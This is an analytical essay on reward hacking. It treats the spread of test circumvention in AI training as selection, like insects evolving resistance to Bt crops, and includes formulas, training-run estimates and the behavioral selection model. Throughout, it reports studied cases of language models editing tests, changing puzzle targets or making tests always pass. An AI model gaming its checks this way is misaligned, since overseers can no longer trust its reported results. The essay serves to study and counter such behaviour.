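# Selection Pressure Against Constraints as a Model of How AI Systems Circumvent Them

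## The question and the ideas it needs

Selection pressure against constraints is one explanation of how a rule, filter or test loses its effect over time. The constraint holds back most variants, so the few that succeed despite it become more common. Biologists have long studied this process in insects, weeds and bacteria that evolve resistance to the chemicals people use against them. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have collected many cases of learning systems that score well by defeating the purpose of the score. It is an open question whether this happens in the same way. The answer matters in practice because biologists have tested several ways of slowing resistance, which might also work for AI systems.

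Since 1996 farmers have grown maize, cotton and other crops that carry genes from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) and so produce proteins that kill certain insects. Some insects have gene variants that let them survive on these plants and breed while others die. *Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance* (Carrière and Tabashnik, 2023) reports at least 26 cases, in 11 species and seven countries, of enough resistance to undermine pest control in practice. *Benefits, concerns, and sustainable alternatives to genetically modified crops* puts the number of reported cases in 2005 at three.

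The program comes from a number-game exercise in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). A language model receives several numbers and a target, and has to combine the numbers, using each exactly once, to reach the target. A test then checks the answer, but the model can edit the files that hold the problem and the test. After training that rewarded passing the test, one small model passed without solving the puzzle about 60% of the time, in every such case by changing the target to a number it could reach.

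The hypothesis is that the surviving insect and the altered puzzle spread for the same reason: each succeeds under a constraint, and whatever succeeds becomes more common in the next round. No established theory connects the two literatures. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) comes close by comparing weak safeguards to low doses of antibiotic. Doses too weak to stop susceptible bacteria favour resistant ones, and an agent that repeatedly meets weak safeguards can likewise learn to get around them. Most other links between pests and programs are inferences, and their strength depends on how closely the parts of the two cases correspond.

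### Variation, inheritance and selection

Evolution by natural selection needs variation (individuals differ), inheritance (offspring resemble their parents) and selection (some variants leave more offspring than others). Selection pressure here means the difference in success that makes one variant spread at another's expense, and resistance means a heritable ability to survive a treatment that used to work. *Dominance and fitness costs of insect resistance* notes that susceptibility to the Bt toxin varied within pest species before anyone sold Bt crops. The toxin can therefore select among insects that already differ, without having to cause the resistance itself.

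Suppose one insect in 1,000 is resistant, breeds true, and leaves twice as many offspring as the others. The odds of picking a resistant insect start at 1 to 999 and double every generation. The resistant share is about 3% after five generations and about half after ten. Biologists often track the logarithm of the odds, which here rises by a constant 0.69 or so each generation. This rate is the selection coefficient. A farmer watching the field would see very little change for the first five generations and then a collapse, although the selection pressure stayed the same throughout.

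Selection can act only when there are differences in success. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes small models whose code can copy itself with heritable mutations, which supplies variation and inheritance. The first model copied itself too well for selection to show any improvement, so the researchers deliberately built a poor copier and let it evolve.

### How training favours some behaviour over other behaviour

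A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (parameters) that together assign a probability to each possible next word or action. The model is called a policy when viewed as a rule for assigning those probabilities. Developers first train it on a large amount of text, then usually adjust it in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they supply worked examples, and the training algorithm changes the parameters to make similar outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a program or a person gives each one a numerical reward, and the algorithm makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that might receive reward for bringing a mug nearer the sink and lose some for breaking it.

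Reinforcement learning has the ingredients of selection. Attempts at the same task differ, reward reinforces some of them, and the changed parameters carry the effect into the next round. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains in detail how computations inside a model gain influence when the behaviour they cause earns reward.

*Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) objects that many AI models are single entities which generate no heritable variation of their own. This seems right about whole models, but it has less force against the hypothesis, because behaviours compete with one another for probability within a single policy during a training run. The objection survives in a weaker form. The paper also points out that a shared training objective makes even a population of models converge, and a policy that has converged leaves little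 variation for selection to act on.

Reinforcement learning also differs from natural selection in how behaviour is inherited. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares mathematical models of natural selection, in which inherited behaviour stays fixed for life, with models in which individuals learn and pass on what they learned. Under natural selection alone, adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the best variant starts out rare. With inherited learning, the time no longer depends on how rare that variant was at first. Reinforcement learning appears to fall between the two. Each update changes the policy directly, as learning does, but an action the model never tries earns no reward and so is not reinforced, much as selection cannot spread a mutation that no insect carries.

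The reward alone determines what the algorithm favours, and it is seldom what the designer wants. The proxy reward is the score the system trains on, and the true reward measures what the designer intended. In the number game, both are defined exactly. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes and 0 otherwise. The true reward, which is not used in training, is 1 only if the expression reaches the original target with the original numbers, each used once. Khalifa and colleagues define reward hacking as a proxy reward of 1 with a true reward of 0.

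The idea is older than language models of this kind. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical office robot that earns reward for an environment free of messes and disables its own vision so that it finds none. This is also called specification gaming, which means satisfying the stated objective without doing what its designer intended. Most importantly for selection, training reinforces such behaviour just as it would reinforce a real solution, as *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) points out. In Lo and Zhao's model, an agent with the wrong evaluation target that searches more, by generating more variants of itself, only reaches the wrong behaviour sooner, while its measured performance keeps improving.

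### Constraint, circumvention and erosion

A constraint is a rule, penalty, filter or test that a designer uses to stop a learning system from scoring well in a particular way. Circumvention is behaviour that gains the reward while defeating the purpose of a constraint that is still formally in place. Erosion is the loss of a constraint's effect as circumvention becomes more common. In the number game, the test is the constraint and moving the target is circumvention. Erosion occurs as a larger share of attempts move the target. The test still runs and returns passes, but a pass less often means that the test's purpose was met.

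Erosion differs from a designer's decision to relax a rule. A developer who drops a penalty because it made a model useless has changed the constraint without any behaviour having to spread. (Customer pressure may lie behind the decision, but that is a separate kind of selection.) Erosion also differs from a single failure, since a filter that misses one bad output may have had that gap from the start.

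Crop scientists have examined this distinction more carefully than AI researchers have. *Magnitude and Extent of Helicoverpa zea Resistance Levels to Cry1Ac and Cry2Ab2* quotes a definition of field-evolved resistance as a "genetically based decrease in susceptibility" caused by exposure in the field. Damage to a Bt crop does not establish that susceptibility has decreased, that the decrease is heritable, or that exposure caused it. Yan, Jing and Wang (2026), in *Operationalizing insect resistance management for commercialized Bt crops*, list other explanations for damage, such as late planting, a mislabelled seed variety or a different pest species. They sort evidence into four states: baseline susceptibility, an early-warning signal, confirmed field-evolved resistance, and practical resistance, where pest control is visibly worse under verified conditions of use.

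The headline measure can also look good while a constraint is failing. Researchers demonstrated practical resistance to one Bt protein in the cotton pest *Helicoverpa zea* in 2005, yet yields of cotton with that protein peaked between 2010 and 2012. A rising proxy reward can likewise hide the failure of a constraint.

Some cases of selection against restraint are harder to classify as circumvention. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports on models that went on training themselves with no safety mechanism in the loop. One model's safety score fell from 99% to about 70%. The models had no standing constraint to circumvent during that training, but a restraint from earlier training weakened once nothing rewarded it. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) derives a similar result in theory. A training environment that rewards only finishing the task favours copies that ignore a rule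 of conduct, and selection removes those same copies once they enter an environment that sometimes rewards following the rule. It seems best to keep both cases separate from circumvention, since the remedy may be as simple as continuing to reward the rule.

### Compliance, plain violation and circumvention

Behaviour under a constraint comes in three kinds, and the number game separates them cleanly.

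| Behaviour | In the number game | Proxy reward | True reward | Nearest counterpart on a Bt crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Reaches the target, using each number once | 1 | 1 | None |
| Plain violation | Uses a number twice, and the test rejects the answer | 0 | 0 | A susceptible insect feeds and dies |
| Circumvention | Changes the target and passes | 1 | 0 | A resistant insect feeds and survives |

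The empty cell is probably the largest difference between the two fields. A grower wants the pest gone, and no way of eating the cotton is acceptable. Any pest that thrives on the treated crop is therefore a failure of the treatment, and the grower can only hope to slow its spread. But a developer wants the model to succeed, as long as it does so in the intended way, so a constraint on AI can fully succeed by making compliance the most rewarded behaviour.

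There is evidence that this happens. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models by reinforcement learning with the same flawed test, and two learned to exploit it while the other six got better at the arithmetic. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used a version of the same arithmetic task and found that training on the proxy reward alone quickly led to gaming. Adding a reward for resembling human demonstrations kept gaming minimal and brought accuracy close to that of a model trained on the true reward, even though a tenth of the demonstrations contained gaming. The method may not always work, and it depends on demonstrations that mostly show the desired behaviour.

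Compliance can earn the most reward only when the model is able to comply. Gui found that nearly every coding model in a test on 20 difficult tasks attempted a shortcut to the answer, and that the attempts were concentrated on the hardest tasks. The balance between compliance and circumvention may therefore shift with task difficulty even if the constraint stays the same.

### Three levels of selection

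Selection may act at three levels. One is within a training run, where some behaviours become more probable at the expense of others under a fixed reward. The comparison with evolution is closest at this level, and researchers can measure the most there.

Developers' revisions form a second level of selection. A company trains a model, inspects it, changes the reward or the training environment, and trains again, keeping the versions it likes. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that this often opposes the first level, because behaviour that earns training reward may fail the developers' separate checks. Revision may also favour faults that those checks do not detect. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) observes that new shortcuts may appear as policies improve, so a single round of repairs is not enough.

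The third level is selection among released models. Customers adopt some and abandon others, and developers use the outputs of successful models to train new ones. Khalifa and colleagues show how new models could inherit circumvention this way. They took puzzle solutions from a stronger model and kept every one that passed the test, a common way of cleaning such data. About 1.2% of the remaining solutions gamed the test. It is much less certain that customers also reward circumvention, since they would have to see the models' scores but not how the models got them.

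Strategies can also spread between agents through text, code and files. *Interactive Alignment* compares this to the way bacteria pass resistance genes to unrelated neighbours on small rings of DNA. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) observed such copying between coding agents without further training. The rate was high in some models and close to zero in others.

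### What would count for and against the hypothesis

The hypothesis makes predictions that do not follow from the general claim that optimisers exploit loopholes. Circumvention should rise from a recorded baseline as training goes on. It should rise sooner where it was more common at the start, and faster where it is rewarded more than compliance. The rise should stop if that advantage is removed, and reverse if circumvention is penalised. Evidence on rates and timing is therefore more useful than another example of a loophole. Dharna and colleagues note that evolutionary search and reinforcement learning have produced strikingly similar exploits, including robots that move without using their feet. This is good evidence that the problem is not limited to one algorithm, but it does not show whether constraints erode at the speeds that selection would predict.

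Evidence against the hypothesis is harder to find, because whenever a constraint holds, a defender can say that the right variant never appeared. Sometimes this is true, since many current models probably finish training without some kinds of gaming that would have been rewarded, because they never produced them. A constraint that holds therefore counts against the hypothesis only if circumvention was present at a measurable rate and earned more reward. One result points that way. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B on the data with 1.2% gaming, and its gaming rate stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, while several other models went on to exploit the test. However, it is unclear whether the model had learned the behaviour from the fine-tuning data in the first place.

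Circumvention with no history of reward would be a more serious problem for the selection model. Unlike bacteria, which do not plan, an AI agent may work out how a constraint operates the first time it encounters it. *Interactive Alignment* identifies this forward-looking reasoning as a limit of the bacterial analogy. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a later post by the same author as the original essay, concedes that the model leaves out how reflection and deliberation affect what an AI system comes to pursue. The order of events may also matter, because a penalty early in training can stop an AI system from ever trying a subtler form of circumvention that would have been rewarded. If effects like these dominate, starting frequencies and differences in reward will predict little.

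The analogy could also be accurate but not useful. Biologists slow the evolution of resistance by leaving part of a landscape free of the toxin, or by varying and combining treatments. If similar measures do not slow the erosion of constraints in AI systems, the analogy describes the problem but does not help anyone design better constraints.

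## How training selects behaviour, in formulas

To use the hypothesis to predict when a constraint will fail, we need a rule for how fast a favoured variant spreads. Population genetics has a simple rule for two variants, and in theory one kind of reinforcement learning follows it exactly. The algorithms developers use most deviate from it, mainly in how they treat rare behaviour.

### Two variants

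Let p be the share of a population that belongs to the more successful of two variants. If its members leave w times as many offspring as the others, the odds p/(1 − p) grow by a factor of w every generation. Taking logarithms turns the repeated multiplication into addition:

ln(pₜ / (1 − pₜ)) = ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) + s·t, with s = ln w

Here p₀ is the share at the start, pₜ is the share after t generations, and s is the selection coefficient. Rearranging gives the time a variant needs to reach any chosen share:

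t = (final log-odds − starting log-odds) / s

Log-odds of zero mean a share of one half. A variant at 1 in 1,000 has log-odds of about −6.9, and one at 1 in 10,000 has about −9.2. The resistant insects, which started at 1 in 1,000 and doubled their odds every generation (s = 0.69), took ten generations to reach half. They would have taken a little over thirteen if they had started ten times rarer, and twenty if s had been halved. If circumvention spreads by this rule, a designer can delay it far more by reducing the advantage it confers than by making it rarer before training starts.

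The share grows at a rate of roughly s·p·(1 − p), which is about 250 times slower when the share is 1 in 1,000 than when it is one half, so a graph of the share looks flat for a long time. A graph of the log-odds would rise in a straight line from the first generation, which makes it more useful for monitoring a constraint.

For any number of variants the corresponding rule is the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, in which each variant's share grows in proportion to its present size and to the gap between its fitness and the average:

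dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ·(fᵢ − f̄)

With two variants, this reduces to the earlier rule, where s is the difference between their fitnesses. Because only this difference affects selection, a penalty that falls equally on compliance and circumvention lowers the overall reward from training without changing the selection between them.

### Reward and the penalty for drift

In reinforcement learning, reward corresponds to fitness. Developers often add a penalty for drifting from a reference model π_ref, usually the model before this stage of training. They usually measure drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the outputs y of the model being trained, π. It is zero when the two models agree. Training then maximizes the average reward minus β times the divergence, where β sets the weight of the penalty.

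The best policy under this objective has a simple form. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one output to another cannot improve the total, so the quantity r(y) − β·ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must be the same for every output. Solving for π gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

Training multiplies each output's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the output's reward. The log-odds of one behaviour over another shift by the difference in their rewards divided by β.

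Suppose a circumventing behaviour starts with a probability of 0.1% and earns 0.5 more reward than the alternative. At β = 0.1, its odds grow by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and its share in the optimal policy is about 13%. At β = 0.05, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the share is about 96%. The share reaches half at β ≈ 0.072. Halving β can therefore turn circumvention from an occasional behaviour into the usual one, with the loophole, the reward and the starting model unchanged.

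The same formula describes training without a fixed reference if the algorithm is natural policy gradient. This method measures the size of an update by the change in the policy's probabilities, whereas ordinary gradient methods measure it by the change in the parameters. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) shows that each natural policy gradient update maximises reward minus a KL penalty for leaving the current policy. According to *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025), the policy after many steps is the starting policy times the exponential of the sum of the values so far, each weighted by its step size.

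If the rewards stay constant, k steps of size η produce the penalised optimum with β = 1/(kη). With a step size of 0.1, the behaviour in the example would reach 13% after 100 steps and 96% after 200. Training for twice as long has the same effect as halving β. However, a drift penalty tied to a fixed reference rises as circumvention spreads, until it cancels the reward advantage and the log-odds stop growing. Without such a penalty, they keep growing as long as training continues.

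This ceiling applies to good behaviour too. An honest skill that starts at 0.1% and brings the same extra reward can also reach only 13%, because the penalty depends only on distance from the reference. That probably limits how far a developer can raise β to suppress circumvention.

Real training does not reach the optimal policy. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, list the reasons: a network can represent only some policies, its training data are a finite sample, and the search for the best parameters stops early, often on purpose. They still argue that strong optimisation systematically favours resistance to control mechanisms, because these mechanisms rule out some high-scoring courses of action. The formulas support the narrower claim that a restriction creates selection against itself only when the forbidden route scores higher than the best permitted route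 that the model can find. The strength of that selection is the difference between the two scores.

### Why rare behaviour can stay rare

A policy usually stores a score, or logit, for each possible action and converts the scores into probabilities with softmax, so the log-odds of any two actions equal the difference between their scores. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) derives how training changes these scores when a model is a weighted mixture of fixed behaviours. Under natural policy gradient, each behaviour's score grows at a rate equal to its average reward. The log-odds of two behaviours therefore change at a rate equal to the difference in their average rewards, and each behaviour's share of the mixture follows the replicator equation exactly.

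Plain policy gradient adds one more factor, pᵢ, so each score grows at pᵢ·(rᵢ − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward. The update is therefore proportional to how often the policy chooses the behaviour. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) identifies this as the reason plain softmax policy gradient is so slow to raise the probability of an unlikely action.

Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several attempts at the same task, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the spread of rewards in the group. When nearly every attempt gets the same result, the spread is small, so dividing by it enlarges the update and partly makes up for the rarity of the other result. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that when rewards are either 1 or 0, a behaviour's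 share p changes at a rate proportional to [p(1 − p)]^1.5. The exponent is 1 under the replicator equation and 2 under plain policy gradient.

These exponents greatly affect waiting times. The table shows how long a behaviour takes to reach half of all attempts when it earns a reward of 1 and all other behaviours earn 0. One unit of time is how long its log-odds would take to rise by 1 under the replicator equation.

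| Starting share | Natural policy gradient | GRPO | Plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 20 | 108 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 63 | 1,013 |
| 0.01% | 9.2 | 200 | 10,017 |

Making the behaviour ten times rarer adds a fixed 2.3 units to the wait in the first column, roughly triples it in the second, and multiplies it by ten in the third. The earlier advice to designers therefore depends on the algorithm. Under the replicator equation, there is little point in making circumvention rarer before training, but under plain policy gradient, doing so could keep it from showing up for an entire run. Details of the algorithm can also change which column applies. For instance, Rad and colleagues find that adding a KL penalty for each step away from the current policy makes GRPO follow the replicator equation again.

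Plain policy gradient can even favour the lower-reward of two behaviours for a while. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* compares an honest approach, which earns 0.8 on average because the model can solve only 80% of the tasks, with a hack that always earns 1. Suppose the policy starts with 10% honest attempts, 1% hacks and 89% failures that earn nothing. The honest approach's score then rises nearly eight times as fast as the hack's, because the policy tries it more often. Once honest attempts dominate, the average reward is close to 0.8, so the honest approach's score barely changes, while the hack still earns more than the average and slowly takes over. A constraint could therefore hold for most of a training run and then fail, with no change to the constraint or the reward. In the model the hack always takes over eventually, although a real run may stop before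 then.

The extra factor also slows the response to a change in reward. Hennes and colleagues simulate a player who must match an opponent's coin. The opponent shows heads for the first 40% of rounds and tails after that. By the time of the switch, plain policy gradient has made tails so unlikely that it recovers slowly, while a method equivalent to the replicator equation adapts quickly. Exploitation of a loophole that opens late in training should likewise spread more slowly if the policy has nearly abandoned the behaviour involved. Circumvention that has almost completely taken over would at first be just as slow to remove, because p(1 − p) is the same at 99.9% as at 0.1%.

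### An estimate from a training run

Few papers report enough data to estimate s for a circumventing behaviour, but *Steering RL Training* (2025) does. In its experiment, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, learned to pass coding problems by overwriting the function that ran the tests. Before training, 0.09% of its responses hacked the test or tried to. After 200 steps of GRPO, about 79% hacked it successfully without solving the problem. The log-odds rose from −7.0 to 1.3, or about 0.042 per step, so the odds doubled roughly every 17 steps.

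The first percentage includes every attempt to overwrite the function, while the second leaves out the 14% of responses that both overwrote it and solved the problem. Counting all attempts in both percentages gives a rise from 0.09% to about 93%, or 0.048 per step.

On either count, the rise was uneven. The model took some 80 to 100 steps to discover the loophole. If the log-odds barely moved in the first 80 steps, the rate over the other 120 was about two-thirds higher than the average, or 0.07 per step on the first count and 0.08 on the second. A slow start is consistent with the GRPO column in the table, though chance probably also played a part. When 0.09% of responses attempt the hack, a batch of 256 contains an attempt only about once every four steps, so most early updates had none to reinforce.

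Late in some runs there was another shift, from responses that solved the problem and overwrote the test to responses that only overwrote it. Once the overwritten test guarantees a pass, a correct solution adds no reward, so selection no longer maintains problem-solving. The two-variant model doesn't capture this shift because it counts both kinds of response as the same variant.

The figure of 0.04 is also specific to this run, because the size of a training step is arbitrary. A higher learning rate would raise s per step without making the loophole any more rewarding. The estimate is useful for comparing runs with the same settings, but it is not comparable to a selection coefficient per generation of moths.

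### The behavioral selection model

So far the competing units have been behaviours, but a network can produce the same behaviour for different reasons, and the reasons may matter more once training is over. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris apply selection to these reasons in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, published in December 2025. Their unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside the AI that influences its actions. They define a pattern's influence as the extent to which the actions depend on it, and suggest measuring this by disabling the pattern and calculating the KL divergence between the action probabilities with and without it.

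The central claim is that a pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes gets it selected. Suppose an AI wants to see a high reward number in its log files. If it edits the files without changing the reward used in training, training does not strengthen that desire. But if its best option is to pass the tests, which raises both the logged reward and the training reward, training does strengthen the desire, even though nobody ever rewarded the log entry itself. Working out how fit a motivation is therefore requires tracing which actions it leads to and whether they affect selection.

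The claim implies that when an AI can earn more reward by disobeying instructions than by following them, training selects against the instruction-following motivation its developers intended. Developers' checks between training runs may counteract this selection.

Besides selection, the model includes what the essay calls implicit priors, meaning everything apart from reward that makes some patterns likelier than others. One source is the text a model first trained on, and a preference for patterns that are simple or quick to compute may be another. Mallen and Shlegeris compare the model to Bayesian inference, in which a prior probability combines with evidence to give a new one. The formula with π_ref and β has the same structure, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) in place of the evidence. It also shows why the fittest pattern may not become the most likely one. In the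 earlier example, at β = 0.1, the behaviour with the higher reward still ended up with a probability of only 13%.

Barzdukas and colleagues tested a simple case of this model. They fine-tuned a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions as "Alice" or "Bob" with about equal probability. Alice answered correctly when the question was labelled A and refused when it was labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. They then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. The model learned to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B, although the questions were identical apart from the label. Training on B selected Bob instead. The result held in three other models, one of them with 27 billion parameters, and a version with twenty personas also settled on the one that received the most reward.

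No reward depended on the name or on what happened with the other label. Both changed because they were linked to the behaviour that earned reward, much as a neutral gene can spread because it sits near a useful one on a chromosome. The experiment is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can select among behaviours a model already has. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training, since the researchers built the competing personas and marked them with explicit labels.

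In May 2026 Mallen clarified why the model considers motivation as well as behaviour. Different motivations can lead to the same behaviour in training and very different behaviour later. In the number game, an AI motivated by reward and an AI with a narrow habit of editing one file would both change the target and pass, so counting circumventions during training cannot distinguish them. If the developers then moved the test to a new format, only the first would have any reason to look for another loophole.

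The main objection is that the model omits reflection. In a comment on the essay, Oliver Habryka expects reflection to be among the main forces that shape what powerful AIs want, and Mallen accepts in a clarification that it might even be the dominant one. Mallen compares this to how people's motives owe a great deal to culture as well as to natural selection. The objection seems most serious for behaviour after training. During training, an AI that reasons its way to a new aim still loses that aim if acting on it keeps earning less reward. After deployment, this correction may not happen, and it would then be hard to predict the AI's behaviour from a starting frequency and a reward difference.

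### Is gradient descent selection at all?

A more basic objection is that "selection" is just a loose word for optimisation, because a training run has no population, only a single model that gradient descent adjusts in whatever direction improves the score. Mutations also arise regardless of whether they will be useful, whereas the changes to a network are aimed at higher reward from the start.

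The first half of the objection has a good answer, at least for reinforcement learning. The same equations hold if we read the probabilities in a policy as the shares of different types in a population. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits this "population-policy equivalence" to Bloembergen and colleagues in 2015. Rad and colleagues point out that GRPO estimates the average reward from a limited group of attempts, so the policy deviates randomly from its expected path, much as gene frequencies drift by chance in small populations. These deviations shrink with the square root of the group size. Whether a behaviour with a probability of 0.1% spreads or disappears may depend on whether it turns up in the first few groups.

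The answer does not apply to supervised fine-tuning, where the model's own attempts do not compete. When a model learns circumvention from worked examples, the process is closer to copying than to selection.

The point about directed change is harder to dismiss. In the equations of Rad and colleagues, a behaviour with zero probability stays at zero, just as selection cannot spread a missing mutation. But a language model can reason its way to a new attempt, so its variation is not blind. Training one behaviour can also change others, because they all share the same parameters. *Steering RL Training* removed every successful hack from the training signal, yet hacks still rose to 0.9%, apparently because related attempts still earned reward. Insects offer no close parallel, since killing every resistant insect would end the inheritance of resistance.

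*Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, tries to include this spillover in the mathematics. It starts from equations like the replicator equation and lets a way of reasoning that is rewarded in one training environment become more common in others. The model also gets better at each way of reasoning the more it uses it. In simulations, a habit of thinking about how to get reward could start out very rare and still dominate if training covered enough different environments. The rarer the habit was at the start, the more environments this took. Nobody has yet tested this on a real model. If the post is right, a general habit of looking for loopholes will spread faster than we would predict from the reward difference on one task.

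The clearest prediction to survive testing is about whether training raises or lowers accuracy. Rad and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters to write Python programs while randomly corrupting its rewards. Their theory predicts the direction of change from the chance that a correct program passes minus the chance that a wrong one does. Accuracy rose during training when this difference was positive and fell when it was negative. Noise that left the difference positive slowed learning but did not reverse it.

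That result offers only limited reassurance about circumvention, because the basic theory assumes every wrong answer is equally likely to pass. Suppose a test passes 90% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones. If one rare kind of wrong program overwrites the test and always passes, it has an advantage of 0.1 over the correct programs, and selection favours it. A test's average accuracy therefore does not show whether selection will erode the test. A designer needs to compare the reward for honest attempts with the reward for the most successful way of cheating.

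The comparison also changes during training. A hack that always works has an advantage of 0.8 over honest attempts that succeed 20% of the time, but only 0.05 over ones that succeed 95% of the time. If a model becomes competent quickly, most of the pressure may disappear before circumvention spreads. This would fit the number game, where most of the models learned the arithmetic and left the target alone.

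The dependence on starting frequency also still holds, and it is stronger in GRPO and plain policy gradient than biologists' usual model implies. The steady rise in log-odds no longer holds, because it requires natural policy gradient, constant rewards and behaviours that do not influence one another, and few training runs meet even one of these conditions. The formulas are therefore more reliable for ranking loopholes by how dangerous they are than for predicting the step at which a constraint will fail.

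## Where the first circumventing behaviour comes from

Selection can spread only what already occurs, and its formulas take a trait's starting share as given. We need a separate account of how the first resistant insect arises, or the first attempt in which a model edits a test. The answer affects which precautions can work. If circumvention enters through the training data, a developer may be able to remove it before the model has earned any reward for it.

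### Resistance before and after the first treatment

*The evolutionary origins of pesticide resistance* (Hawkins, Bass and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two main origins of resistance. Standing variation is the set of variants a population already carries when farmers first use a pesticide. A *de novo* mutation arises only after treatment has begun. It starts as a single copy, which can easily be lost by chance, so it is likely to spread only if it brings a large advantage. Many individuals usually carry a standing variant, so it can spread with a smaller advantage. Mechanisms that give only partial resistance, or that have serious drawbacks, are therefore more likely to come from standing variation.

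According to Hawkins and colleagues, fungal pests mostly become resistant through new mutations and weeds often through standing variation, while insects become resistant in both ways.

Blackgrass, a weed of European cereal fields, is a well-studied case of standing variation. Kersten, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Standing genetic variation fuels rapid evolution of herbicide resistance in blackgrass*, sequenced two genes that herbicides target. Of 27 populations with resistance mutations in one of the genes, 23 had at least two that arose independently. In simulations of 30 generations of spraying, resistance came from mutations older than the herbicide in 25.5% of runs and only from new ones in 4.2%. Resistance from new mutations also took 10 to 15 generations to begin. Direct evidence comes from 685 dried blackgrass specimens, among which one from nearly a century before the herbicides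 existed carried a resistance mutation. However, the simulations produced less variety than the real fields contained, and *The genetic architecture and spatiotemporal dynamics of adaptation across human‐modified landscapes* points to growing evidence that resistance also arises anew repeatedly, within and across species.

*Strategies for the control of Rhipicephalus microplus ticks* gives a range of 10⁻² to 10⁻¹³ for the frequency of resistance variants in insects and their relatives before treatment. If a variant's odds doubled every generation, one at the top of this range would reach half the population in about 7 generations, and one at the bottom would take 43. But a variant at 10⁻¹³ almost certainly has no copies in a population of a million, so a mutation must first produce it, which can take a long time. Researchers screened 70 million grain amaranth plants for new resistance to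 a herbicide and found none, which Kersten and colleagues convert to a rate of at most about 1.4 in 100 million.

Low frequencies are also hard to measure. Confirming a frequency of 1 in 1,000 takes between 1,000 and 10,000 tests. *High Susceptibility to Cry1Ac and Low Resistance Allele Frequency* reports an estimated frequency of 0.0011 for resistance to a Bt protein in a Brazilian moth, based on 212 families in which no larva survived. The true frequency could have been anywhere from zero to four times the estimate. Assuming that resistance is rare can be a serious mistake. *Effectiveness of the High Dose/Refuge Strategy for Managing Pest Resistance* reports that in 1997, a resistance variant in Arizona's pink bollworms was about 100 times more common than the theoretical threshold.

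### What a model already does

The softmax function never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, so strictly, every circumvention a model could write is standing variation. In practice, a circumvention matters only if the model attempts it during training. The run in *Steering RL Training* contained about 51,000 attempts (200 steps of 256). At a constant probability of 1 in 10,000 per attempt, a hack would appear about five times in such a run. At 1 in 100,000 it would have a 40% chance of appearing at all, and at 1 in a million a 5% chance. How well rarity protects a constraint therefore depends on the length of the run. With 100 times as many attempts, even the one-in-a-million hack would almost certainly appear.

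Biologists can isolate new mutations by starting an experiment from a single cell, so that any resistance must have arisen since. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) takes a similar precaution by using language models from late 2024, before reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards became a standard part of training. Earlier training of this kind therefore could not have given them hacking habits. This precaution is weaker, because the models had still learned from large amounts of human text and code.

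Resistance can also enter a population through migration, which *Independently evolved and gene flow‐accelerated pesticide resistance in two‐spotted spider mites* lists as an alternative to both standing variation and new mutation. The nearest equivalent in AI is probably training on another model's outputs, because the new model can pick up circumvention without discovering it independently.

### Contaminated examples in the number game

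Khalifa and colleagues' number game, *Countdown-Code*, allows a direct test of this route. The model receives the puzzle and the test as two files and must return both in full, so it can change the puzzle or rewrite the test as easily as it can fill in the answer. The model is told in its instructions that it will receive reward only if the test passes and the format is right.

Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B were the two models that learned to game the test under direct reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues then gave the other six a preliminary round of fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model, o4-mini, which had occasionally cheated when it could not solve a puzzle, for example by making the test always return "True". About 190 of the 15,599 fine-tuning examples (1.2%) were gamed solutions.

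After fine-tuning, the models still almost never gamed the test, so a brief check at that stage would probably have found nothing wrong. Reinforcement learning then raised the gaming rate in some models, within 100 steps in the quickest cases. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80–90% during training. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B gamed 96% of puzzles when it always gave its most likely answer and 85% when it sampled its answers. Two smaller models, Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, stayed below 20%, and Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero.

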